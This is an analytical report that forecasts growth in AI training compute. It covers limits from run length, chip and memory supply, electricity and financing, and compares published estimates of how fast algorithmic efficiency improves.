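Extending a training run from three months to six doubles its compute without adding chips. It also raises both of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limits fourfold, because they depend on the square of the training time. But if training compute grows 5× a year, one doubling covers only about five months of growth, and developers can't keep doubling the length of their runs for long. Epoch AI notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and methods would be out of date by the time a longer run finished.

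At the growth rates given in earlier sections, a fixed budget buys about 3.6 times as much effective compute each year, because chip speed per dollar grows about 1.3× and training efficiency about 2.8×. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and must keep the chips and methods chosen at the start. Starting later gives the developer better chips and methods but less time to train. Effective compute is highest when the run lasts 1 ÷ ln 3.6 years, or roughly nine months, so a developer planning a longer run would get a better model by starting later.

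## How many chips can be made, powered and paid for

Training runs longer than about nine months are rarely worthwhile, so further growth in training compute depends mainly on how many chips developers can get. Chip factories, memory makers, electricity suppliers and lenders all limit that number. A forecaster can estimate how much growth each of them allows and which limit developers will reach first.

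### Where past growth came from

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also finds that training compute for AI models of all kinds has grown 4.4× a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending.

Epoch AI has also fitted separate trends to the number of chips, the length of the training run and the speed of each chip, using the largest models since 2018.

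| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total | Can it continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% | While supply and budgets allow |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% | Until about 2027 |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% | Yes, but probably more slowly |

The three rates multiply to 3.6×, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because many developers publish only some of these figures. Utilisation may have added another 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable data.

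Growth from longer training runs will end first. Epoch AI estimates that frontier runs will reach the nine-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, annual growth in training compute falls from 5× to 3.6×. If chips get 1.41× faster each year, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run by 3.5× a year instead of 2.5× to maintain 5× growth.

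The 5× trend is also less certain for the past year than for earlier years. Grok 4 still topped Epoch AI's list in September 2026, but developers of closed models have released little information about training since early 2025, so a larger run may have gone unreported. The 5× rate is therefore measured only up to mid-2025, and forecasts that apply it to later periods assume the trend continued.

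### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Later figures suggest it was a lull. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, but they brought in nearly $20 billion in the following quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* in Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the TPUs Broadcom supplies to Google doubled between the second and third quarters.

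Training runs draw on the installed stock, which is all chips sold so far minus those that owners have retired or not yet switched on. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. Many sources still use an older count of total sales, the "more than 15 million" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Retirements make little difference so far, because eight-ninths of a stock that triples every year is less than two years old.

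The stock of chips has recently grown faster than sales. It tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million, as companies bought 13.3 million more. If sales grow 2.5× in 2026, buyers will add 33 million chips and the stock will grow 2.7×, to 53 million. Another year of the same sales growth would multiply the stock by 2.6, to 137 million. The stock's growth rate keeps falling towards that of sales. Assuming instead that the stock triples every year through the end of 2029 gives nearly twice as many chips.

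### The share that one run takes

The hardware equation from the first section also works for the whole world's chips. With 16 million H100-equivalents, 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers:

16 million × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 seconds ≈ 2×10^29 FLOP a year

Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP is about a quarter of one percent of that. (Fewer chips were running when xAI trained it, so its share at the time was closer to half a percent.)

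If the largest run grows 5× a year and supply grows 2.5×, the run's share of supply doubles every year. At that rate, the share takes 4.3 years to grow 20-fold, from 0.25% to 5%. The table varies both growth rates, starting from a run of Grok 4's size at the end of 2025.

| Growth of largest run | Growth of supply | Share multiplies each year by | Years to 5% | Years to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
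| 6× | 2.5× | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| 5× | 2.5× | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| 5× | 3× | 1.7 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.6 | 6.4 | 9.3 |

A training run's share of a year's compute understates the share of the world's chips it occupies while it lasts. A three-month run that uses 5% of a year's compute needs 20% of the world's chips for those three months, and one that uses 20% needs 80%. Spread over nine months, the same runs need 7% and 27%. No developer has had close to 80% of the world's chips, so runs of about three months would have to fall behind the 5× trend well before they reached 20% of a year's compute.

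### What a single developer can use

OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 103,000 two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. That was 10–15% of the chips then running. Epoch AI puts Anthropic at 1 million or more and xAI at 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned far more, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly under half of them, because Google also rents chips to cloud customers and runs its recommendation systems on them. These four developers and Meta's laboratory together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

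At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's chips could perform about 2.1×10^28 FLOP a year, so a training run the size of Grok 4's would have used 2.4% of a year's compute. Experiments use much of the remaining compute. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to neither inference nor training runs for its models.

The leading developers can grow faster than the industry as long as they can take chips from other users. OpenAI's compute has grown about 4× a year. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which gave it more compute without anyone making a new chip. This can't last long. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow 4× a year while the total grows 3×. Their share doubles in 2.5 years and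 reaches about 80% in five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the total.

### Logic wafers and packaging

An AI chip has three main parts: logic dies that do the arithmetic, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold the data, and a base layer that connects them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the logic dies by printing them on discs of silicon called wafers. It also joins the parts in a process called CoWoS, the leading form of advanced packaging.

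Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Packaging and memory therefore held back production that year. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

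By early 2026 the shortage had spread to logic wafers. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and around 100% by the end of the year. TSMC delayed maintenance to keep the machines running.

AI used only 12% of wafers across several generations of factory equipment, from 5 to 3 nanometres, but wafers still ran short because the newest AI chips, such as Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7, all need the 3-nanometre lines. Phone makers want the same lines, and TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when AI companies would pay more. If AI chips doubled their use of wafers each year and capacity stayed the same, their share across all these generations would rise from 12% to 96% in three years.

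TSMC can't add capacity quickly, because a new factory takes two to four years to build. According to CNAS, TSMC and the large memory makers also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although ChatGPT had already set off the boom in AI spending. They had reason to be careful, because during the chip shortage of 2021 customers ordered the same chips twice to make sure of getting them, and manufacturers who expanded in response lost money. Customers could be double-ordering again, so real demand may be lower than the figure given by TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, who says it is about three times what the company can make.

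TSMC is expanding fast and plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). In *台积电法说会*, an article on TSMC's October investor call, 张 (2026) counts nearly 25 construction projects. A second factory in Arizona should begin production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. Wei said in April 2026 that supply would catch up with demand in 2027. That date looks too early, since customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028.

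### The memory shortage

Memory may take longer to recover. AI chips already use almost all HBM, so their designers can't get more by outbidding other industries. Memory makers have to produce more HBM, usually in factory space that would otherwise be used for DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. Each extra gigabyte of HBM takes as many wafers as three to four gigabytes of DRAM, so a factory that is already full has to cut its DRAM output by that much.

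Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and industry analysts cited by CNAS expected the memory shortage to shrink the PC market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Each generation of AI chip carries more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the density of memory chips has barely improved for a decade, so manufacturers can only produce much more by building factories. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. Earlier booms and busts bankrupted most of their competitors, so they are cautious about expanding. The head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030.

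Nvidia has responded by ordering supplies far in advance. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. Such contracts give memory makers a reason to add capacity, but leave less memory for smaller chip designers in the meantime.

### Electricity and building time

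OpenAI's data centres drew up to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents would need about 18 gigawatts. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of tens of gigawatts, which is comparable to New York State's peak demand.

Leading chips do about 40% more computation per watt each year. If the stock of compute grows 2.5× a year, power use grows 1.8× a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). Over four years, that would be a tenfold increase, to about 180 gigawatts at the end of 2029.

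A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by late 2028 should already have permits or be under construction. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, it could perform 4.6×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, about nine times the compute used to train Grok 4. A training run that followed the trend of 5× growth a year would reach that size in December 2026.

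The largest single sites look likely to grow more slowly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would reach 6 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to be more than twice as large as Colossus 2, should have only 3.7 million by then. With that capacity, Hyperion could perform 1.1×10^28 FLOP in 90 days. The 5× trend reaches that amount in mid-2027, about half a year earlier. To stay on the trend, developers would have to train for longer or connect several sites.

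### Who pays

If training costs rise 3.5× a year, they grow 150-fold in four years. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of over a trillion dollars for 10^30 FLOP implies that a run of Grok 4's size costs about $500 million, so the largest run in mid-2029 would cost about $75 billion. This assumes that training compute grows 5× a year and the cost of each operation falls by a factor of 1.43 a year (5 ÷ 3.5). If chips improve by only the 1.3× a year assumed earlier, costs rise 3.8× a year and the 2029 run would cost about $110 billion.

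A developer whose largest training run in 2029 cost $75 billion would have to spend much more than that in total. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, so a $500 million run would have taken about 3% of it. Even if the $75 billion run took a tenth of its developer's budget, that budget would have to be $750 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at over $47 billion a year in May 2026 and would have to grow 16-fold in three years to cover this. It grew tenfold in 2025, but from a much smaller base.

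The cloud companies that build most of the data centres have increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. Performance per dollar is growing 49% a year, so they can buy 2.5 times as much computing power each year (1.7 × 1.49), which matches the growth in chip sales. Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years of 70% growth would take it to over $8 trillion. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of the five largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

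So far lenders have been willing to finance AI computing capacity. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Of this, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the machines.

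Broadcom, which profits from every TPU sold, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75% interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion has no guarantee and pays 8.5%. The guarantee is worth somewhat less than this difference suggests, because the guaranteed lenders are also repaid first. Google gives similar support to $15.2 billion of loans for the data centres.

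Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute in the near term. The evidence is good for deals of this size, but it comes from one company during a period of extraordinary growth. Because of the guarantees, a sharp fall in demand for AI would reduce Broadcom's sales at the same time as it had to cover Anthropic's debts. Lenders would probably then demand much better terms for the next deal.

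### Which limit comes first

The answer has changed from year to year and depends on whom one asks.

| Source | Period | Tightest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Packaging and HBM |
| Microsoft | Late 2025 | Electricity |
| C. C. Wei, TSMC | January 2026 | TSMC's wafers |
| Brad Lightcap, OpenAI | March 2026 | Memory |
| CNAS | May 2026 | Logic wafers and memory |

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because a company that has secured chips notices the lack of power, while one with empty data centres notices the lack of chips. The limits also affect one another. A company that expects to be short of electricity orders fewer chips, which gives chip makers less reason to expand.

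CNAS relies heavily on statements by executives, many of them made to investors, and it uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. But prices support its account. Renting an H100, a chip from 2022, cost more in early 2026 than several years earlier, although better chips had come out since. Nvidia's production decisions also suggest that capacity is scarce. When sales of its older H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved that chip's TSMC capacity to its newer Rubin chips.

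Chips and memory will therefore most likely be the tightest limit through at least 2027. Electricity could become the tightest limit again as new factories open in 2027 and 2028. Finance will probably become a limit later, unless investors lose confidence sooner, because spending that grows 70% a year would soon take up a share of the world economy that only very large AI revenues could justify.

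### Competition from inference

Developers use the same chips to serve customers and to train models. A developer that moves chips from inference to training loses revenue immediately, while a better model brings in money only later. Early in 2026, Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours to cope with demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that even nearly $700 billion of capital spending in 2026 would not buy enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money pays for future capacity.

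In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimate how much inference the world's chips could do. They imagine that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, run Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model with a trillion parameters. The chips sit in racks of 72, and each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. If B users share a rack of GB200s, serving all of them takes:

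computation: 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory traffic: 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

The 869 milliseconds are almost entirely the time needed to read the model's weights 1,000 times, once for each token of the answers. The total time is set by whichever takes longer, computation or memory traffic. With 100 users, memory traffic takes 919 milliseconds and the rack produces about 109,000 tokens per second. With 869 users, both take 1.3 seconds and output reaches 667,000 tokens per second. Beyond that, computation takes longer than memory traffic, so adding users makes everyone wait longer without increasing output.

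Emberson and Sevilla compared their model with 111 benchmark runs and found that real systems are slower than it predicts. They lowered their estimate of a GB200 rack's output to 400,000 tokens per second, even with a common technique for speeding up answers. They estimate that total capacity grows 3.4× a year.

They estimate demand from several rough indicators. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about 10× a year, and so has an estimate of the total for all providers. They also calculate that software engineers would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second if all those who work with AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. If demand grows 10× a year and capacity 3.4×, the ratio of demand to capacity rises 2.9× a year. The last two columns of the table show how long demand would take to catch up with capacity.

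| Tokens sent per request | Capacity (output tokens per second) | Years until shortage, low demand | Years until shortage, high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 0.8 | Already short |

The result depends heavily on request length, which changes capacity 40-fold. AI agents send long requests, so a shortage would affect them first. The capacity estimate also leaves out 60% of the world's computing power and assumes closed models cost about as much to run as Kimi K2.6. Its growth rate may be too low for agents, given the 4.6-fold yearly rise in agent capacity mentioned earlier.

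The demand figures are even less reliable. A token from a small model that summarises search results counts as much as one from a trillion-parameter model, though it needs far less compute. If much of the 10× growth came from small models, demand for compute grew more slowly than demand for tokens, and the comparison with 3.4×, which assumes a fixed model size, exaggerates the shortage. Rising rental prices are better evidence that demand has outgrown supply, but they don't show by how much.

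A forecast of training compute depends on whether inference takes a growing share of a developer's chips. For example, compute for the largest training run might grow 5× a year if that run's share of chips stayed constant. If the share halved once and then held steady, the largest run would reach any given size about five months later. If the share halved every year, growth would slow to 2.5× a year.

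## Measuring how fast better algorithms and data save compute

If chip shortages or competition from inference hold back the largest training runs, developers can still improve their models by getting more out of each operation. Forecasters can't count these gains the way they count chips. Economists similarly can't count productivity, so they estimate it as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure AI efficiency the same way, as the improvement that extra training compute doesn't explain. Any mistake about how much compute a model used, or how much compute helps, therefore ends up in the efficiency estimate.

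### Two models with nearly the same score

The simplest measurement compares the training compute of an older and a newer model that reach the same level of performance. Aaron Scher compares such a pair in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in December 2025. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, on 18 trillion tokens. Its training compute was an estimated 8.6×10^24 FLOP, calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens plus 10% for post-training. Seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which took about 7.8×10^23 FLOP. Before post-training, the two models score almost the same.

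The newer model therefore needed 11 times less compute. Raising 11 to the power of 12/7.5 converts this to a yearly rate of about 46×.

Another pair of models gives a much lower rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but does far better on the knowledge test MMLU. Based on how MMLU scores rise with compute among OpenAI's models, Epoch AI estimates the gain at 2× to 5× a year. Because the estimate depends so much on which pair is chosen, researchers combine data from many models.

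### A line through the cheapest models

One way to measure the gain is to choose a score, go through all models in order of release, and keep each one that reached the score with less compute than any model before it. When the compute these models used is plotted on a logarithmic scale against time, the slope of a line through the points gives the yearly gain.

Scher did this for 12 score levels, using Epoch AI's compute estimates for about 80 models from 2023 to 2025. He measured performance with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that averages ten benchmarks. The median gain was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57×. The results for single levels varied enormously:

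| Score level | Models on the line | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2.1× |

Some of the extreme values come from measuring over short periods. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and it performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The gap arose because xAI used a lot of compute for the score Grok 4 reached, not because methods improved that fast.

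Missing data can also make a line too steep. GPT-4 is the first model in Scher's data to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20, so all four lines start from its very large training run. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate, so it can't be used to start the level 5 line at a lower point.

Errors in the compute estimates don't cancel out, because the method keeps only the lowest figures. A model whose estimate is three times too high usually drops out of the comparison, while one whose estimate is three times too low may set the record. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year because a couple of models had wrong estimates. The lowest estimate also tends to fall when more models are released each year, even if typical methods stay the same.

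A critic who discussed the results with Scher suspected that they depended heavily on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted this but still saw the spread between levels as a sign that the method was unreliable. The median is the better figure because a few extreme levels have little effect on it. Scher's own estimate, which also draws on other studies, is 20× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

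### A scaling law with a time term

A statistical model can use every data point, including those from AI models that set no record. It also averages over many score levels, so researchers don't have to choose one. But according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

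The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the eight-month halving time used earlier. Its researchers collected results from around 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. This gave them 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each one predicted text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They then fitted a scaling law in which both sources of error shrink with time:

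loss = A/N^α × e^(−a × years) + B/D^β × e^(−b × years)

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The exponents α and β describe how much increasing N and D helps, while a and b describe how much methods improve each year. The preferred version leaves out the irreducible loss because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

The yearly gain in data efficiency depends on the ratio of b to β. With b = 0.036 and β = 0.04, which are close to the fitted values, better methods reduce the data term by 3.5% a year. To get the same reduction from more data, a developer would need e^(0.036/0.04), or about 2.5, times as many tokens. The same calculation with a and α gives the gain for parameters, and multiplying the two gains gives the gain for compute.

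By this measure, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI has since used updated data to recalculate the interval for the yearly factor as 1.5 to 64.

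The trend implies a total gain of about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×, so the total depends on the formula holding far beyond any direct comparison. The formula also can't separate better algorithms from better training data, because cleaner text and a more efficient learning method both lower the loss for a given number of tokens.

### When some laboratories are better than others

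The time term gives every developer in the same year the same quality of methods. Parker Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this can distort the result. Suppose one company has excellent methods and therefore trains on a modest amount of data, while a rival with poor methods compensates by using far more data. Their models end up about equally good. Because the formula treats the companies as equally skilled, the extra data appears to have achieved almost nothing. The fitted β is therefore too small, and the formula attributes most of the improvement over the years to better methods.

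Whitfill found a sign of this. Experiments that vary the amount of data but keep the method fixed give a β of around 0.37, about nine times the fitted value of 0.04. With β = 0.37 in the example above, a 3.5% reduction in the data term is equivalent to using only 1.1 times as much data, instead of 2.5 times.

The factor of nine applies to the logarithm of the yearly multiple, not to the multiple itself. If the whole 2.7× a year were overstated this much, the true gain would be about 1.1× a year, and the compute needed for a given result would take more than six years to halve.

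This is a worst case, and Whitfill calls the factor a first-pass estimate because the two values of β could differ for other reasons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes the gap to the size of the models in its data. The standard formula can also underestimate growth if the companies with the most data also have the best methods. In Whitfill's simulations with a true growth rate of 45% a year, the formula gave 93% when good methods were paired with less data and 16.5% when they were paired with more.

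In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) drop the assumption that all developers are equally good. They studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025, excluding reasoning models. Their formula relates a model's score on MMLU-Pro to its training compute, release period and developer. Scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

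Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. After adjusting for compute and developer, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for those from the first. That gain matches the effect of using 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the compute-equivalent gain is roughly 3.5× per year.

This is close to the older estimate, so differences between developers probably haven't inflated that estimate ninefold. But the yearly rate is uncertain, because the whole gain appears between the first and second periods and none between the second and third. Two models from the same developer can also differ 41-fold in efficiency, even after adjusting for release date, and a developer may still base the amount of compute it uses for a model on how well its methods work.

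### Measuring broader abilities

Predicting the next token is only part of what developers want from a model. Single benchmarks cover more useful skills, but models soon get nearly everything right on them, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models. They related the score to training compute:

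capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The term b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. Ho and colleagues found k by comparing models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's rise with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute.

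The estimate's weak point is k, which is based on only 12 Llama models. Llama 2 alone gives a gain of 4× a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the intervals for the three generations together run from 1× to 50×. If extra compute seems to help less, more of the improvement has to come from better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no clear reason to exclude it.

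*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability differently, using the time horizon estimated by the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the horizon grew with roughly the 0.45th power of training compute. If horizons double every seven months, effective compute must then grow about 14× a year. Raw compute grows about 4× a year, so better methods and data must account for the remaining 3.5×, which matches the paper's estimate (95% interval 1.9× to 37×). The interval is wide mainly because this study, too, estimates the effect of compute from a few model families.

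### Distilled models and leaked tests

Small models are often trained on the outputs of larger ones, a practice called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of more than 30× if only DistilBERT's own training run is counted. But BERT had to be trained first, so training both models took about 3% more compute than training BERT alone.

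Mertens and colleagues' data show how leaving out a larger model's training compute can affect a trend. The least compute that any major developer's model needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Minitron's figure, about 2.5×10^21 FLOP, is enough to train 4 billion parameters on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia could use so little because it made the model by cutting down a larger one, whose training isn't included in the figure.

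Leaving out distilled models doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies often don't disclose which models they distilled. Excluding the known ones made little difference to Ho and colleagues' result, which was 6× a year without them and 5× with them.

Benchmarks also exaggerate progress, because their questions spread across the internet into later training data and developers train for the skills that popular benchmarks reward. A new model can then beat an older one by more on the test than in ordinary use. Uneven progress across tests is one warning sign. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that models reached at each level of compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the best score for a given amount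 of compute kept rising. Mertens and colleagues likewise found a larger shared gain on a mathematics test, 11× instead of 7.5×. Developers may have focused on mathematics, so these gains could be real, but progress in one subject is a poor basis for a general rate.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher's figures describe how quickly developers can reproduce an existing result with less compute. When developers instead try to reach a level of capability that no model has reached before, forecasters can use the efficiency gain to estimate how much further a given amount of compute will go.

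Catching up with the most capable model is usually easier than surpassing it. Later developers know that the result is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the output of the model they are trying to match. None of this helps the developer of the most capable model in the same way. Distillation, for example, reduces the compute needed for an existing ability but does not create a model better than the best available teacher.

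The growth of frontier capability gives a rough test of which rates are plausible. In Ho and colleagues' data, the best models gained 0.55 points a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. At k = 0.168, effective compute must have grown 26× a year. If raw compute grew 5×, efficiency contributed about 5×, or between 3× and 11× over the whole interval. With the same growth in raw compute, an efficiency gain of 57× a year would have raised capability by 0.95 points a year, far more than the best models gained. (The test depends on k. With Llama 3.1's value of 0.12, efficiency would have contributed 20×.)

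Mertens and colleagues attribute even more of the frontier's progress to compute. They compared Llama 2 70B with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 2.5 points higher in log-odds. Greater compute added 2.9 points and shared progress added 0.7, while GPT-4.5's low efficiency for an OpenAI model subtracted 1.3. However, they used an outside estimate of 4×10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times the figure for Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute added 2.2 points, which would still be the largest contribution. They also found the same pattern when they left out all models with outside estimates.

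Mixing the two kinds of progress confuses policy work. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrain advanced AI, quotes efficiency gains of 3× to 60× a year. The upper figure matters for how soon a small, unmonitored group of chips could reproduce a dangerous model. A forecaster who instead multiplied it by 5× growth in training compute would predict frontier progress of 300× a year.

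### Training compute and the price of answers

By most estimates, the price of using AI has fallen faster than the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. Scher found that the price per token at a given score fell by a median of 37× a year. But sellers can lower prices by accepting smaller profits or using cheaper chips, and a low price per token saves less if a model needs more tokens for each answer.

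The Qwen pair shows that a model that takes less compute to train can cost more to run. The newer model took one-eleventh as much compute to train as the older one and, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, clearly outperforms it. But it also produced about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. Scher estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model, 11 times the $3.40 it cost with the older one.

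Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Scher cites, accounted for the number of tokens and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell 5× to 10× a year. After they removed the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, the fall was about 3× a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, notes that this agrees well with the eight-month halving time and with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4× a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute needed to run models, while the halving time describes the compute needed to train them.

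The newest estimate also combines the two. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) needed a rate for inference and focused mostly on the result from Gundlach and colleagues. Because that result covered few models and a short period, Tadepalli pooled it with three estimates for training, which gave a rate of 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×.

### Choosing a rate for a forecast

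| Source | Data | Method | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 231 models, 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | Statistical model | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) |
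| Scher | About 80 models, 2023–2025 | Line through cheapest models | 16× (median) | 2–30,000× (across score levels) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Statistical model with developer differences | About 3.5× | Not given |
| Anson Ho, Epoch AI | Earlier studies | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates | Pooling | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Anson Ho, a lead author of both *Algorithmic progress in language models* and the 38-benchmark study, gave his estimate in February 2026. It is higher than his published results partly because it includes post-training, which existing studies barely capture. Companies disclose little about how much compute post-training takes, so his figure is an informed guess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate of 2× to 6× a year.

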